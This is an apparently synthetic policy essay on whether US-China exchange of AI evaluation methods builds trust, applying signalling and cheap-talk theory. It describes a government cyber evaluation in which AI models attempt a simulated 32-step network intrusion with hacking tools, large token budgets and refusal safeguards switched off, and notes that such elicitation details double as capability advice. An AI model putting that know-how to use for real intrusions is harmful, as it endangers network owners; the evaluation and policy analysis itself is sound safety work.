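# Whether sharing only AI evaluation methodology between rival states builds real trust

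## What would be shared, what would be withheld, and what trust means

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Governments and AI companies use evaluations to check new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The United States and China build the world's most advanced models, and each worries about what the other's models can do. In May 2026, *The Economist* described in *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* how the two governments could agree on testing methods without opening their laboratories to each other or sharing the results.

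Observers disagree about whether sharing only evaluation methods would build any trust. Some expect that officials and engineers who compare methods will come to know each other's work, and that this low-risk exchange will make it easier to check each other's claims later. Others reply that the step is too easy to show good intentions, because a government that planned to exploit its rival could describe its tests as readily as an honest government could.

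Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart official talks on AI, which had lapsed after a 2024 meeting in Geneva. After Xi visited the United States in September, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced a China-US AI Dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

### One evaluation, part by part

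The proposal needs a line between evaluation methodology and findings. Methodology is how testers design, run and score a test. Findings are the results, in particular which dangerous things a given model can do. An actual test helps show where that line is clear and where it is not.

In July 2026 two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could carry out cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the main exercise, "The Last Ones", which assumes an attacker who already has a foothold in a company's network and leaves the rest of the break-in to an AI model. The model must steal data from a protected internal database in a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines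 in four subnets. The attack path has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the exercise, explains that the model must scout the network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reverse-engineer software along the way.

The next part is elicitation, the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. Each attempt had a standard limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In earlier runs of the exercise, testers gave models Kali Linux, a standard collection of hacking tools, and condensed the record of their previous work so they could continue through a very long attack. For the closed American models in the comparison, the testers switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse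 such requests.

The testers scored The Last Ones by the average step reached over ten attempts and by the number of attempts that completed the whole path. CAISI also places models on a single scale of cyber skill, on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should solve that task about 91% of the time. Kimi K3's place on this scale had a wide margin of error because it rested on one other test, a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

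A threshold for concern is the score at which somebody has to act, for instance by delaying a release. The assessment doesn't set one. Instead, the testers judged that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it access. They added that the simulated network is easier to attack than a real target because it has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built path to the goal.

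Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and two models in earlier testing had completed it in six and seven of ten attempts.

If two rivals agreed to share methodology alone, the parts of this test might divide as follows.

| Part | What a government could share | What it would hold back | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
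| Threat assumed | An intruder already inside a weakly defended network | Nothing | Methodology |
| Task set | Size of the network, number and kinds of steps | The working simulation, its planted flaws and the solution | Disputed |
| Elicitation | Token limit, number of attempts, safeguards on or off | Prompts, agent software, extra training | Disputed |
| Scoring | Average step reached, number of complete attacks | Nothing | Methodology |
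| Threshold | The score at which somebody must act | Which models have crossed it | Disputed |
| Result | Nothing | How far each model got | Findings |

Elicitation is the hardest part to classify as shared or withheld. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute ran The Last Ones on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic had declined to release to the public because of its hacking ability. The model averaged 22 steps and completed three attempts in ten. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, performance was still improving as the model approached the 100-million-token limit, and the testers expected more progress beyond it. The 22-step average therefore means little to a reader who does not know the token limit and the tools. But those same details, given in full, amount to advice on how to get the most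 out of a model. Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that in some areas only a fine line separates working out how to test for an ability from working out how to build it. He would weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability, so a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. If direct technical exchange looks too risky, he would have the two sides discuss broader approaches to testing instead.

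Sharing the task set is disputed because developers could train models on it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that developers could use an evaluation of offensive cyber skill to train that skill into a model. Even without hostile intent, a model trained on the tasks may score well on them and poorly on new ones. To guard against this, American testers at CAISI included two held-out sets they considered uncontaminated, one of them built in-house, among the nine benchmarks they used to evaluate the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. CAISI published the scores. The proposal would do nearly the reverse, sharing the tests and withholding the scores. Secrecy also has a drawback. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) provides an open set of simulated networks because, it argues, the lack of open and reproducible ones was holding back systematic evaluation. The case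 for secrecy is stronger for biological, chemical and nuclear risks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that these evaluations involve sensitive national-security information, which could leak to the partner.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told *The Economist* that data for monitoring AI safety are hard to tell apart from information that helps AI development. The article concluded that keeping results secret could calm fears of a leak. But withholding scores would not prevent the leak RAND warns about, in which the test itself serves as training material. To reduce that risk, a government could describe a simulated network in general terms or hand over tasks it no longer uses, but the rival would then know less about what the current test measures.

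The disagreement over thresholds is partly about which risk matters. RAND worries about technology leaking out, so it counts "red lines", the points at which a model's abilities deserve greater concern, among the non-technical topics that are safer to discuss than tests. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would leave red lines and limits on release until the two sides have recovered some trust, to keep the talks from turning into a negotiation over restraints. Sharing thresholds can also reveal secret test results. If a government has told its rival that it will block the release of any model above a certain score, and then blocks one, the rival can work out roughly what the model scored.

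Changes of method can also reveal findings. After testing Mythos Preview, the British institute announced that simulations without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the most capable models, and that it would build defended ones. Anyone who learns of such a change learns something about the models that prompted it. A regular exchange of methods between rivals would therefore gradually reveal findings, even if the agreement required withholding them.

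### Three beliefs that go by the name of trust

Trust in intentions is the belief that the rival would rather cooperate than exploit one's cooperation. Trust in reports is the narrower belief that what the rival says about its models is true. Trust in the method is the separate belief that a properly run test measures what its designers say it measures.

A state can easily trust a rival's test method without trusting its reports or its intentions. If a Chinese institute ran The Last Ones on an unreleased model and told American officials that the model had reached step 12, the Americans would have good reason to trust the method, since their own testers use it. But they could not tell whether the institute had used the full token budget, or had run the test at all. Sheehan makes a similar point, saying that if Chinese officials claim to be testing for some risk, the Americans "can't just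 take their word for it". As for intentions, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause in AI development in September 2026, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, has quoted the remark.

A state can also hold either of the other two beliefs without the other. It may regard its rival as hostile and still accept a particular report because it can check it. Some people conclude that verification, meaning checks that do not depend on the rival's honesty, should come before trust.

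"Real trust" here means trust in a rival's intentions and in its reports. Sharing methodology could most directly build a third kind, trust in the method itself, because engineers who read a rival's test design can judge its quality for themselves. It is much less obvious whether this would increase trust in the rival's intentions or reports.

### What supporters and opponents expect

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, make the plainest case that sharing methodology builds trust. They want technical experts from government agencies in both countries to meet regularly and share testing protocols, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and other ways of assessing risk before a model's release. Each side would describe its best practices whether or not the other gave something in return, which they expect would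 gradually restore "a minimum level of trust". They do not explain why a rival's description of its tests should make anyone believe its reports. As support, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, recall that American and Soviet experts worked together during the Cold War on techniques for monitoring arms agreements. They suggest that American and Chinese experts could compare ways of red teaming models for biological and chemical risks. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* presents such sharing as a confidence-building measure, an agreed step meant to reduce fear and misreading between rivals, on the way to a system of safety tests and certificates.

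Kyle Chan, also at Brookings, proposes "selective sharing", in which the two governments would begin with limited information and add to it piece by piece, without first negotiating what each side must disclose. They would start with AI incidents, including ones already in the public record, rather than test methods, so his proposal supports sharing methodology only indirectly, through the idea that a small exchange can grow. Chan also told a Brookings audience in October 2026 that it matters that the talks are official, because a dialogue needs a "green light from the top in China".

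Sheehan supports the exchange but argues that it neither needs trust nor has to produce it. He writes that trust between the two powers is currently "both unrealistic and unnecessary". He wants each side to learn from the other and make its own models safer for its own reasons, an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". If a Chinese laboratory learned a better way to test whether a model can evade human control, an accident would be less likely, and Americans would benefit even if they still believed nothing Beijing told them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly names testing models for extreme risks as the place for the two countries to start, and notes that tests in both are new and mostly unstandardised.

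Sheehan expects the talks to reveal something, because in his experience conversation often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. He describes the result as confidence in the rival's understanding, not in its intentions, and grants that it does not guarantee action. This modest claim is plausible, since an official who has never worked on a problem will struggle to answer detailed questions about it. But a state that understands a danger may still decide to accept the risk.

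The named opponents mostly object to proposals broader than an exchange of methods. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, comes closest to addressing such an exchange. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing sees safety dialogues as a way to get access to American technology. It cites the Geneva meeting, where, by McGuire's account, American experts outlined shared risks and Chinese diplomats complained about chip export controls. McGuire thinks a narrow safety dialogue could build relationships, but would accept one only alongside much tighter export controls, and writes that the talks by themselves "will not change the perspective of the Chinese government".

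Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, arguing that Beijing favours AI agreements because it "intends to cheat" while the United States obeys, and that companies' secrecy about their models makes effective verification impossible. They also argue that in Cold War arms control an unscrupulous party could learn more about the other side's weapons than it gave away. That last argument would also apply to exchanging test methods, but the charge of cheating would be weaker because such an exchange sets no limits to break. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* draws the same distinction, supporting talks and voluntary norms but opposing formal commitments because they restrain only the side that keeps them. Gordon Chang of the Gatestone Institute, by contrast, calls China's willingness to talk about AI a "trap".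 Ryan Fedasiuk, another former Biden official, suggested to *The Economist* that China's stated concern about AI safety is a performance meant to make the Americans look bad.

Chinese doubts are similar. Some people in China fear that a request for safety data is a ruse to obtain the country's technical secrets, *The Economist* reported. Tong Zhao, an arms-control expert at Carnegie, told the magazine that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically stronger partner. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) describes a worry in China that talk of safety is a pretext for preserving America's lead. It also reports an allegation by American officials that China sends spies to track II dialogues, the unofficial meetings of academics and retired officials where much of the discussion has taken place. In the same article, Jiang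 Tianjiao of Fudan University thinks the two sides may share more information, but doubts that they will agree on concrete joint steps without an accident or crisis.

Much of this is suspicion of one government, and a reader who knew that government to be sincere could set it aside. McGuire's observation that the Chinese government has long wanted a dialogue on AI safety is harder to dismiss. If a state would enter the talks whether it meant to cooperate or to take advantage, then its participation is no evidence of either intention. McGuire does not use the terms of signalling theory, but this is that theory's central objection to sharing methodology. An act reveals a state's good intentions only if a state without them would lose too much by doing the same.

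## The signalling argument that free sharing proves nothing

The rule that a signal must be harder to send for those who lack the quality it signals comes from labour economics. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers can judge applicants whose ability they can't observe before hiring. In the paper's main example, less able applicants are worth 1 to an employer and abler ones are worth 2. Both groups can get education, which in this example doesn't make them better at the job. Each unit of education costs a less able applicant 1, counting time and effort as well as money, and an abler applicant 0.5.

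Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching that level costs an abler applicant 0.75, leaving 1.25, which is more than the 1 paid without it. It would cost a less able applicant 1.5, leaving only 0.5, so they skip it. The employer can now tell the groups apart, and its experience with hires confirms the belief behind the wage offer. Economists call this a separating outcome because applicants of different types (here, levels of ability that only the applicant knows) act differently, so their actions reveal their type.

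In a pooling outcome, all types act alike, so an observer can't learn who is which type. Among job applicants, this can happen when nobody studies, but also when everybody does. Suppose half the applicants are more able, and the employer pays 1.5 for 0.4 units of education and 1 for anything less. Both groups then find the 0.4 units worth getting, so all the applicants bear the cost of education and the employer still can't tell the groups apart.

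A costly act can therefore be uninformative. In Spence's model, education can separate the more able from the less able only if it costs the less able more. Even then, it may not. If education came only in lumps of one or three units, the less able could copy one unit, and three would cost even the more able too much. Rival states could face the same gap between handing over the description of a test, which almost any government can do, and opening secret laboratories, which almost none will do.

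Spence borrowed "signals" and "indices" from the political scientist Robert Jervis, whose 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations* had drawn a similar distinction for states. As Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis* (2000), Jervis's signals are gestures a state can easily make whatever its intentions, while indices would require too great a sacrifice to fake, or are too much a part of the state's make-up. Scholars now usually speak of cheap talk and costly signals. Cheap talk is a message that the sender loses nothing by sending, that nobody can check and that binds nobody. A costly signal is an act that an exploitative state would lose too much by imitating. Describing one's tests to a rival looks like a signal in Jervis's sense, while holding back one's most profitable model after a bad test result would come closer to an index.

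### From equal costs to unchanged beliefs

Applied to AI testing, the argument has four steps:

1. Describing a test costs a government little.
2. It costs an exploitative government no more than a trustworthy one.
3. Both kinds of government want their rival to think them trustworthy, so both share.
4. An observer who expects both kinds to share has no reason to change their mind when one does.

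The argument depends mainly on the claim that sharing burdens trustworthy and exploitative states equally. When Spence's applicants all bought 0.4 units of education, they paid for it but revealed nothing. The argument would therefore still hold if sharing were a heavy burden, provided it was equally heavy for every state. This matters to the dispute over whether sharing is really free. A shared test can leak useful techniques, but a leak hurts a trustworthy state too. The risk of leaks would make sharing a signal of good intentions only if an exploitative state had more to hide in its tests.

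Nobody has measured how often either kind of state would share, but invented numbers show how little sharing could change an observer's belief. Suppose that 40 of 100 outwardly identical rivals are trustworthy and 60 are exploitative, so an observer gives any one of them a 0.40 chance of being trustworthy. If trustworthy states share their methods with probability 0.95 and exploitative ones with probability 0.90, then 38 trustworthy and 54 exploitative states share. Seeing a state share therefore raises the observer's estimate only from 0.40 to 38/92, or about 0.41.

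The argument uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. Suppose *p* is the probability, before any sharing, that a state is trustworthy. If trustworthy states share with probability *a* and exploitative states share with probability *b*, then the probability that a state is trustworthy, given that it shared, is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). When *a* equals *b*, this equals *p*, so sharing leaves the belief unchanged, which is called complete pooling.

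Now suppose the act disadvantages exploitative states, so they do it with probability 0.20. The same 38 trustworthy states do it, but only 12 exploitative ones do. The observer's belief that a state doing it is trustworthy rises to 38/50, or 0.76.

Whether a belief of 0.76 justifies cooperating depends on what the observer stands to lose. Suppose the two states are in an assurance game, where each side prefers mutual cooperation but defects if it expects the other to defect. A state gets 4 if both cooperate, 3 if it exploits a cooperating rival, 2 if both defect and 0 if the rival exploits it. If the rival cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating brings 4*q* on average, and defecting brings 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Cooperating is better only when *q* is above 2/3, so a belief of 0.76 is high enough to justify it, while 0.41 is far too low.

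If a state starts with a belief of 0.40 that its rival is trustworthy, an act can change its decision only if a trustworthy rival is more than three times as likely to perform it as an exploitative one. For free sharing, that ratio is only about 1.06 (0.95 against 0.90). The required belief also rises with the stakes. If the payoff from being exploited were −4 instead of 0, the state would need a belief above 0.86, and even the costly act would not be enough. These figures assume that a trustworthy rival will cooperate. In practice the state would need to be more certain, because a trustworthy rival has its own doubts and may defect out of fear.

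A refusal to share changes the observer's belief more than an acceptance does, because nearly every state accepts. In the example, 2 trustworthy and 6 exploitative states decline, so a refusal cuts the observer's belief that a state is trustworthy from 0.40 to 2/8, or 0.25. Across all 100 rivals, the tiny rises from the 92 that share cancel the large falls from the 8 that refuse. An offer to exchange methods could therefore be a useful test of the other side even if acceptance proves almost nothing.

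But that use depends on why states refuse. A well-meaning government might decline because it feared a ruse to obtain its secrets. If trustworthy states refused with probability 0.10 and exploitative ones, eager to look good, with probability 0.05, a refusal would raise the belief that the rival is trustworthy to 0.57. An observer who doesn't know why the rival refused can't be sure whether to raise or lower that belief.

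### Acts that an exploitative state would avoid

The payoffs also show why a large sacrifice isn't enough to prove that a state is trustworthy. An exploitative state might get 4 for exploiting its rival, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 if both defect and 0 if the rival exploits it. Winning the rival's trust is then worth 2 to either kind of state, since a trustworthy state can move from 2 to 4 by cooperating and an exploitative one can do so by cheating. If a step that lowered either state's payoff by 1 could win trust, both would take it, and a rival who foresaw this would not be reassured. A step that lowered a trustworthy state's payoff by 1 and an exploitative state's by 3 would separate them, because only the trustworthy state would take it.

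Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that states can reassure each other in this way if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd's historical case, developed further in the 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, is the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev took a series of dramatic and often unilateral steps to disengage the Soviet Union from Europe, and these eventually persuaded even very suspicious observers. An army in the middle of Europe is more valuable to a government that plans to use it, so that government gives up more by withdrawing it. A government that shares the description of an AI test makes no such sacrifice, because it can still do everything it had planned.

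Scholars disagree about how often states can find a suitable step. According to Yoder and Haynes (2020), "offensive realists" think that states have to assume the worst about one another, while their critics reply that well-meaning states should always be able to find a signal costly enough to convince and still safe enough to risk. Spence's example of education sold only in fixed amounts is a reason to doubt that such a signal always exists.

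Much of the work on costly signals between states concerns threats, not reassurance. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make their words credible. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that their own citizens will punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon admitted he was puzzled that this logic doesn't seem to work in every real case. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, offered a partial answer. Mobilising troops is costly but also improves the chance of winning a war, and when a model includes both effects, leaders can bluff even with a costly signal.

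Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more kinds of cost by classifying costs according to when a state incurs them and whether they depend on what it does later. Instalment costs fall due over time whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs come at the start, but the state can recover them if it keeps its word.

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the same four kinds of signal to AI. Several of its examples concern testing. Each meets Spence's condition if it would burden an exploitative state more than a trustworthy one.

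| Kind of cost | When the state pays | CSET's example | Would an exploitative state pay more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | Yes, if somebody can detect the breach |
| Sunk | At once | Large investments in testing facilities | Doubtful, since it has uses for them too |
| Instalment | Over time, whatever happens | Sustained verification of AI systems | Yes, if it has something to hide |
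| Reducible | At once, but it can recover the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret | Doubtful, since it also gains from understanding its models |

Testing facilities may be the weakest of these signals. A government that planned to use AI for cyberattacks would want to know how well its models could carry them out, so it would build the facilities anyway. Large spending on them might show that a state takes AI seriously without showing how it intends to use AI.

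Public commitments are more promising, but they need an audience that can see whether the state has kept its word, and a private exchange of methods without results has no such audience. Verification comes closest to meeting Spence's condition, because any state that lets others check its reports loses some secrecy, but a dishonest one also gets caught.

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender loses something if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs poorly, because a state bears sunk costs whether or not it backs down. The brief also warns that states sometimes send signals by accident, that transparency can conflict with security, and that private companies, which lead much of AI innovation, may not share their government's aims. An American official who describes the government's tests may therefore be sincere but unable to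 speak for the companies that build the models. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that the choice includes how and through which channels to reveal an AI capability, as well as whether to reveal it.

### When costless talk does inform

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote that "words are cheap, not inherently credible when they emanate from an adversary". *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) quotes the line and argues against applying it too broadly. An applicant for a well-paid job can't prove their experience just by asserting it. But if the job is flying a plane, the employer has some reason to believe what applicants say about their flying hours, because both sides want to avoid a crash and an inexperienced applicant who lied would have to fly the plane.

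Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, made this idea precise. In their model, an informed sender talks to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects both. The sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range the truth falls in. Under some further assumptions, the sender's report is more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

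Suppose, for example, that Chinese testers know how serious a shared AI danger is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely, and American officials want to match their precautions to it. Beijing wants American precautions to be 0.1 higher than the danger, perhaps because they slow a competitor down. It therefore has a motive to exaggerate, and the Americans can't trust an exact figure. But they can believe a rougher statement that the danger is "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high". They respond with precautions at the middle of each range, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the danger is exactly 0.3, Beijing wants precautions of 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Otherwise it prefers to tell the truth, saying "low" below 0.3 and "high" above it. If Beijing wanted precautions 0.25 or more above the danger, it would always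 say "high" and the Americans would learn nothing.

Rivals can exchange some believable information about a danger they share, but their claims about their own intentions are harder to believe. In the assurance game, a trustworthy state does better if its rival cooperates, whether it cooperates itself (4 instead of 0) or defects (3 instead of 2). An exploitative state also does better if its rival cooperates, so both would give the same assurances. A common interest in avoiding accidents doesn't help the listener tell them apart.

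Reputation could change this. Spence deliberately left it out by studying applicants who appear on the market too rarely to build one, whereas governments deal with each other for decades. *The Might of the Pen* (Sartori, 2002) models diplomacy as cheap talk in a game without end. In this model, a state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate, and so to get what it wants, in the near future. States therefore have a reason to be honest even when a lie would help them now.

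Sartori's mechanism mostly supports trust in a state's reports rather than its intentions, because a hostile state may also want to be believed. It also works only if lies are discovered. In a crisis, a bluffing state is exposed when its opponent stands firm and it has to back down. A government that misdescribes its tests risks exposure because the other side can try them. But if a government never runs the tests it shares on its own models, or ignores the results, its rival may not find out for years.

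Trager describes another way private words can be credible. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, very delicately, that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against its interests. Germany gave up nothing by sending this reply, and no public audience heard it. Yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria.

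Trager argues that Germany risked a breach with Russia by saying this, and that a Germany that cared less about Austria would have kept quiet. The message was still costless in the technical sense. Trager compares it to a free message that leads the listener to take $100 from the sender. The sender loses the money only because of how the listener reacts, but would still need a good reason to send the message.

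This mechanism works for threats because a state is harmed when its threat is believed. A reassuring gesture has the opposite effect, since a rival that believes it lowers its guard, which is what an exploitative state wants. Trager's defence of purely verbal diplomacy therefore gives little support to the free exchange of test methods, even though it weakens the general claim that mere words convey no information.

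Some friendly messages, however, carry a risk for the sender. In Maddux, Hall and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-16* (2020), a set of reviews of Trager's 2017 book *Diplomacy*, the political scientist Todd Hall describes a state that privately seeks better relations because it expects a conflict with another state. Its message is credible because it reveals a predicament that the listener could exploit. A government that admitted its tests had missed a danger in its own models would take a similar risk, though it would also come close to sharing findings as well as methodology. A polished account of best practice, such as MacCarthy and Schonander propose, would give a rival much less to exploit.

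Trager's evidence for these mechanisms comes partly from British diplomatic papers written between 1855 and 1914. Hall warns that European diplomats of that period shared aims, rules and expectations that may not exist elsewhere. American and Chinese officials have held few formal talks on AI, so they have had little chance to develop shared rules and expectations.

Words can also be credible when they lead to costs elsewhere in the economy. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* models two leaders who announce that they will cooperate. Firms under strong competitive pressure then reorganise their business because they expect the leaders to do so. If the adjustments are costly enough, a well-meaning leader can reveal their preferences just by stating them. A leader who then broke the agreement would leave their country's firms with the losses. An exchange of test methods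 gives firms little reason to adjust, but a trade agreement tied to it might give them more.

### What a rival wants and what it can do

This argument concerns only intentions, so sharing a method may still reveal something about the rival's capabilities. Spence noted that the same qualification can be informative for one job and useless for another, because how hard it is to earn may depend on one ability and not on another. A realistic test of whether a model can break into a network is much easier to write for people who have done such work before. A good test could therefore distinguish skilled testers from unskilled ones without showing whether a government is trustworthy or exploitative. That fits Sheehan's expectation that conversation will show whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk.

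Economists also distinguish between claims a listener can check and claims they can't. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* separates models in which people can withhold information but not lie from models in the tradition of Crawford and Sobel, in which they can also lie. The recipient of a test method can check part of it by running the tasks on its own AI systems to see whether they work. It may have no way to check a statement that an unreleased system failed the test. How much the method shows about the rival's systems therefore depends on the test, not on the sender's motives.

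A recipient that can check what it gets also has reason to wonder what is missing. If China shared its tests for biological weapons but not those for cyberattacks, American officials might suspect it was hiding something about its models' hacking skills. They might be wrong, since fear of a leak would also lead China to withhold those tests. If China did share a demanding cyber test, the officials would learn that its testers know how to measure such attacks, but not whether its government plans any.

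## The formal case for starting with small, cheap steps

A supporter can accept the logic of costly signals and still defend an exchange of test methods. Sharing a method may be a costlier signal than it seems. Rivals also deal with each other repeatedly, so a small first step can lead to larger ones that reveal more. And a shared method might make it easier to check a rival's reports later, even if it doesn't change anyone's view of the rival's intentions.

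### The price of handing over a test

Describing a test takes little staff time, but the description can be valuable to a rival. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas in which rival states might cooperate on technical AI safety: evaluations, protocols (written procedures and best practices), verification research, and infrastructure such as shared computers and testing software. They rated each area for four risks.

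| Area | Advances dangerous AI abilities everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives the rival an opening to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification research | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
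| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Twenty-two researchers judged evaluations to be harder for rivals to cooperate on than protocols or verification research, though they didn't advise rivals to avoid the area. Their ratings are judgements, not measurements, and leave out the benefits of cooperating.

Evaluations can help a rival catch up mainly through elicitation. Researchers found, for example, that language models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step". That instruction is useful in a test, and developers have since built it into some reasoning models. A numerical test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to develop that ability a way to measure progress. The content of a test can reveal other secrets. A government testing whether an AI model could attack the government's digital infrastructure might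 have to describe that infrastructure in detail, and few would show the resulting test to a rival.

Some kinds of testing carry much less risk. Bucknall and colleagues mention tests of whether a model produces false or biased content, methods for making test scores more reliable, and general-purpose software for running evaluations. Protocols get the lowest risk ratings because they mostly record what both sides already know.

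Sharing evaluation methods is a difficult way to build trust in a state's intentions. An exploitative state can share the safe methods as easily as a trustworthy one, so sharing them reveals little about its intentions. Sharing the best elicitation techniques or a working test of cyberattacks might reveal more, but a prudent state withholds these whatever its intentions.

The dilemma would be milder if some of these losses were greater for exploitative states, as a signal of good intentions requires. Cyber tests are the most likely to meet this condition. A government that plans to break into its rival's networks may keep software flaws that nobody else knows about. If it built a test on those flaws and shared it, the rival could repair them, and the government would lose its means of attack. A government with no such plans would lose less. But many governments that don't plan to attack also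 keep such flaws, for spying or for retaliation. And an exploitative government could build its test on flaws that are already public, and the rival wouldn't know whether it was holding back secret ones.

An exploitative state may also care more about staying ahead. *When Goliath Shares with David* (Ganglmair and Holcomb, 2026) models two competitors who take turns having a new idea, with probability *p*, and deciding whether to share it. Each further idea is worth only a fraction *β* of the one before. *θ* is the weight that a competitor puts on having more ideas than the other, rather than simply having many. If each expects the other to keep sharing, both do so as long as *p* × *β* is at least *θ*. With *p* at 0.9 and *β* at 0.8, they share when *θ* is 0.72 or less. In the model, *θ* describes the market and is the same for both sides. But if exploitative states had a *θ* above 0.72 and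 trustworthy ones a *θ* below it, observers could tell them apart by whether they shared.

This test is unreliable because a competitor's willingness to share also depends on the size of its lead. A competitor that starts five ideas ahead, and must hand over all five to begin the exchange, will do so only if *θ* is below about 0.24. So a state with a *θ* of 0.3 would refuse if it were five ideas ahead, while a state with a *θ* of 0.6, which cares twice as much about its lead, would share if it were only one idea ahead. In AI, the country with the better tests may therefore look less cooperative than its rival simply because it has more to lose.

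The same model is somewhat encouraging for supporters, because the original lead affects only the decision to begin. Once the exchange is under way, the condition for continuing doesn't depend on how unequal the two sides were at the start. In a laboratory test of the model, 94.7% of leading players began an exchange when their lead was small and 64.4% did when it was very large, but the size of the lead didn't predict who broke off later. Ganglmair and Holcomb recommend pilot projects and phased disclosure to reduce what the first side to share could lose.

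Swapping methods has another weakness as a signal, because each side gets something in return. Suppose an exploitative state loses 3 by handing over a cyber test and a trustworthy one loses 1. On its own, that gift would be informative. But if the test it gets back is worth 4 to the exploitative state, which will use it to train a model for attacks, and only 1 to the trustworthy state, then the exploitative state gains 1 from the swap and the trustworthy one breaks even. The exploitative state therefore has more reason to trade. A gift with no return would be better evidence of good intentions, which is a point in favour of MacCarthy and Schonander's suggestion that each side describe its practices whether or not the other does.

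### Raising the stakes gradually

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood set out a plan for ending the nuclear arms race, called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction (GRIT). One side begins alone with a conciliatory step, which it announces publicly beforehand, and invites the other to respond in some form. According to the rules that the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reprinted, the first side keeps taking such steps for a considerable time even if the other doesn't respond, but takes greater risks only as far as the other reciprocates.

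Supporters of GRIT point to the summer of 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Within five days Premier Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and within ten days negotiators had agreed on a hotline between the two capitals. It's uncertain how much Kennedy drew on Osgood. The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* says Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book, and Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, found copies listed in the presidential papers. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, first heard of GRIT decades later and recalled that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech announcing the testing halt.

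The episode is weak evidence that small steps build trust in intentions. Neither government gave up anything that would limit its later choices, so a government that meant to exploit the other could have made the same gestures. By the autumn the exchange was stalling. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied it, attributed this partly to the exchange's success, since the Soviets had begun to propose their own steps and the US government feared losing control of the process.

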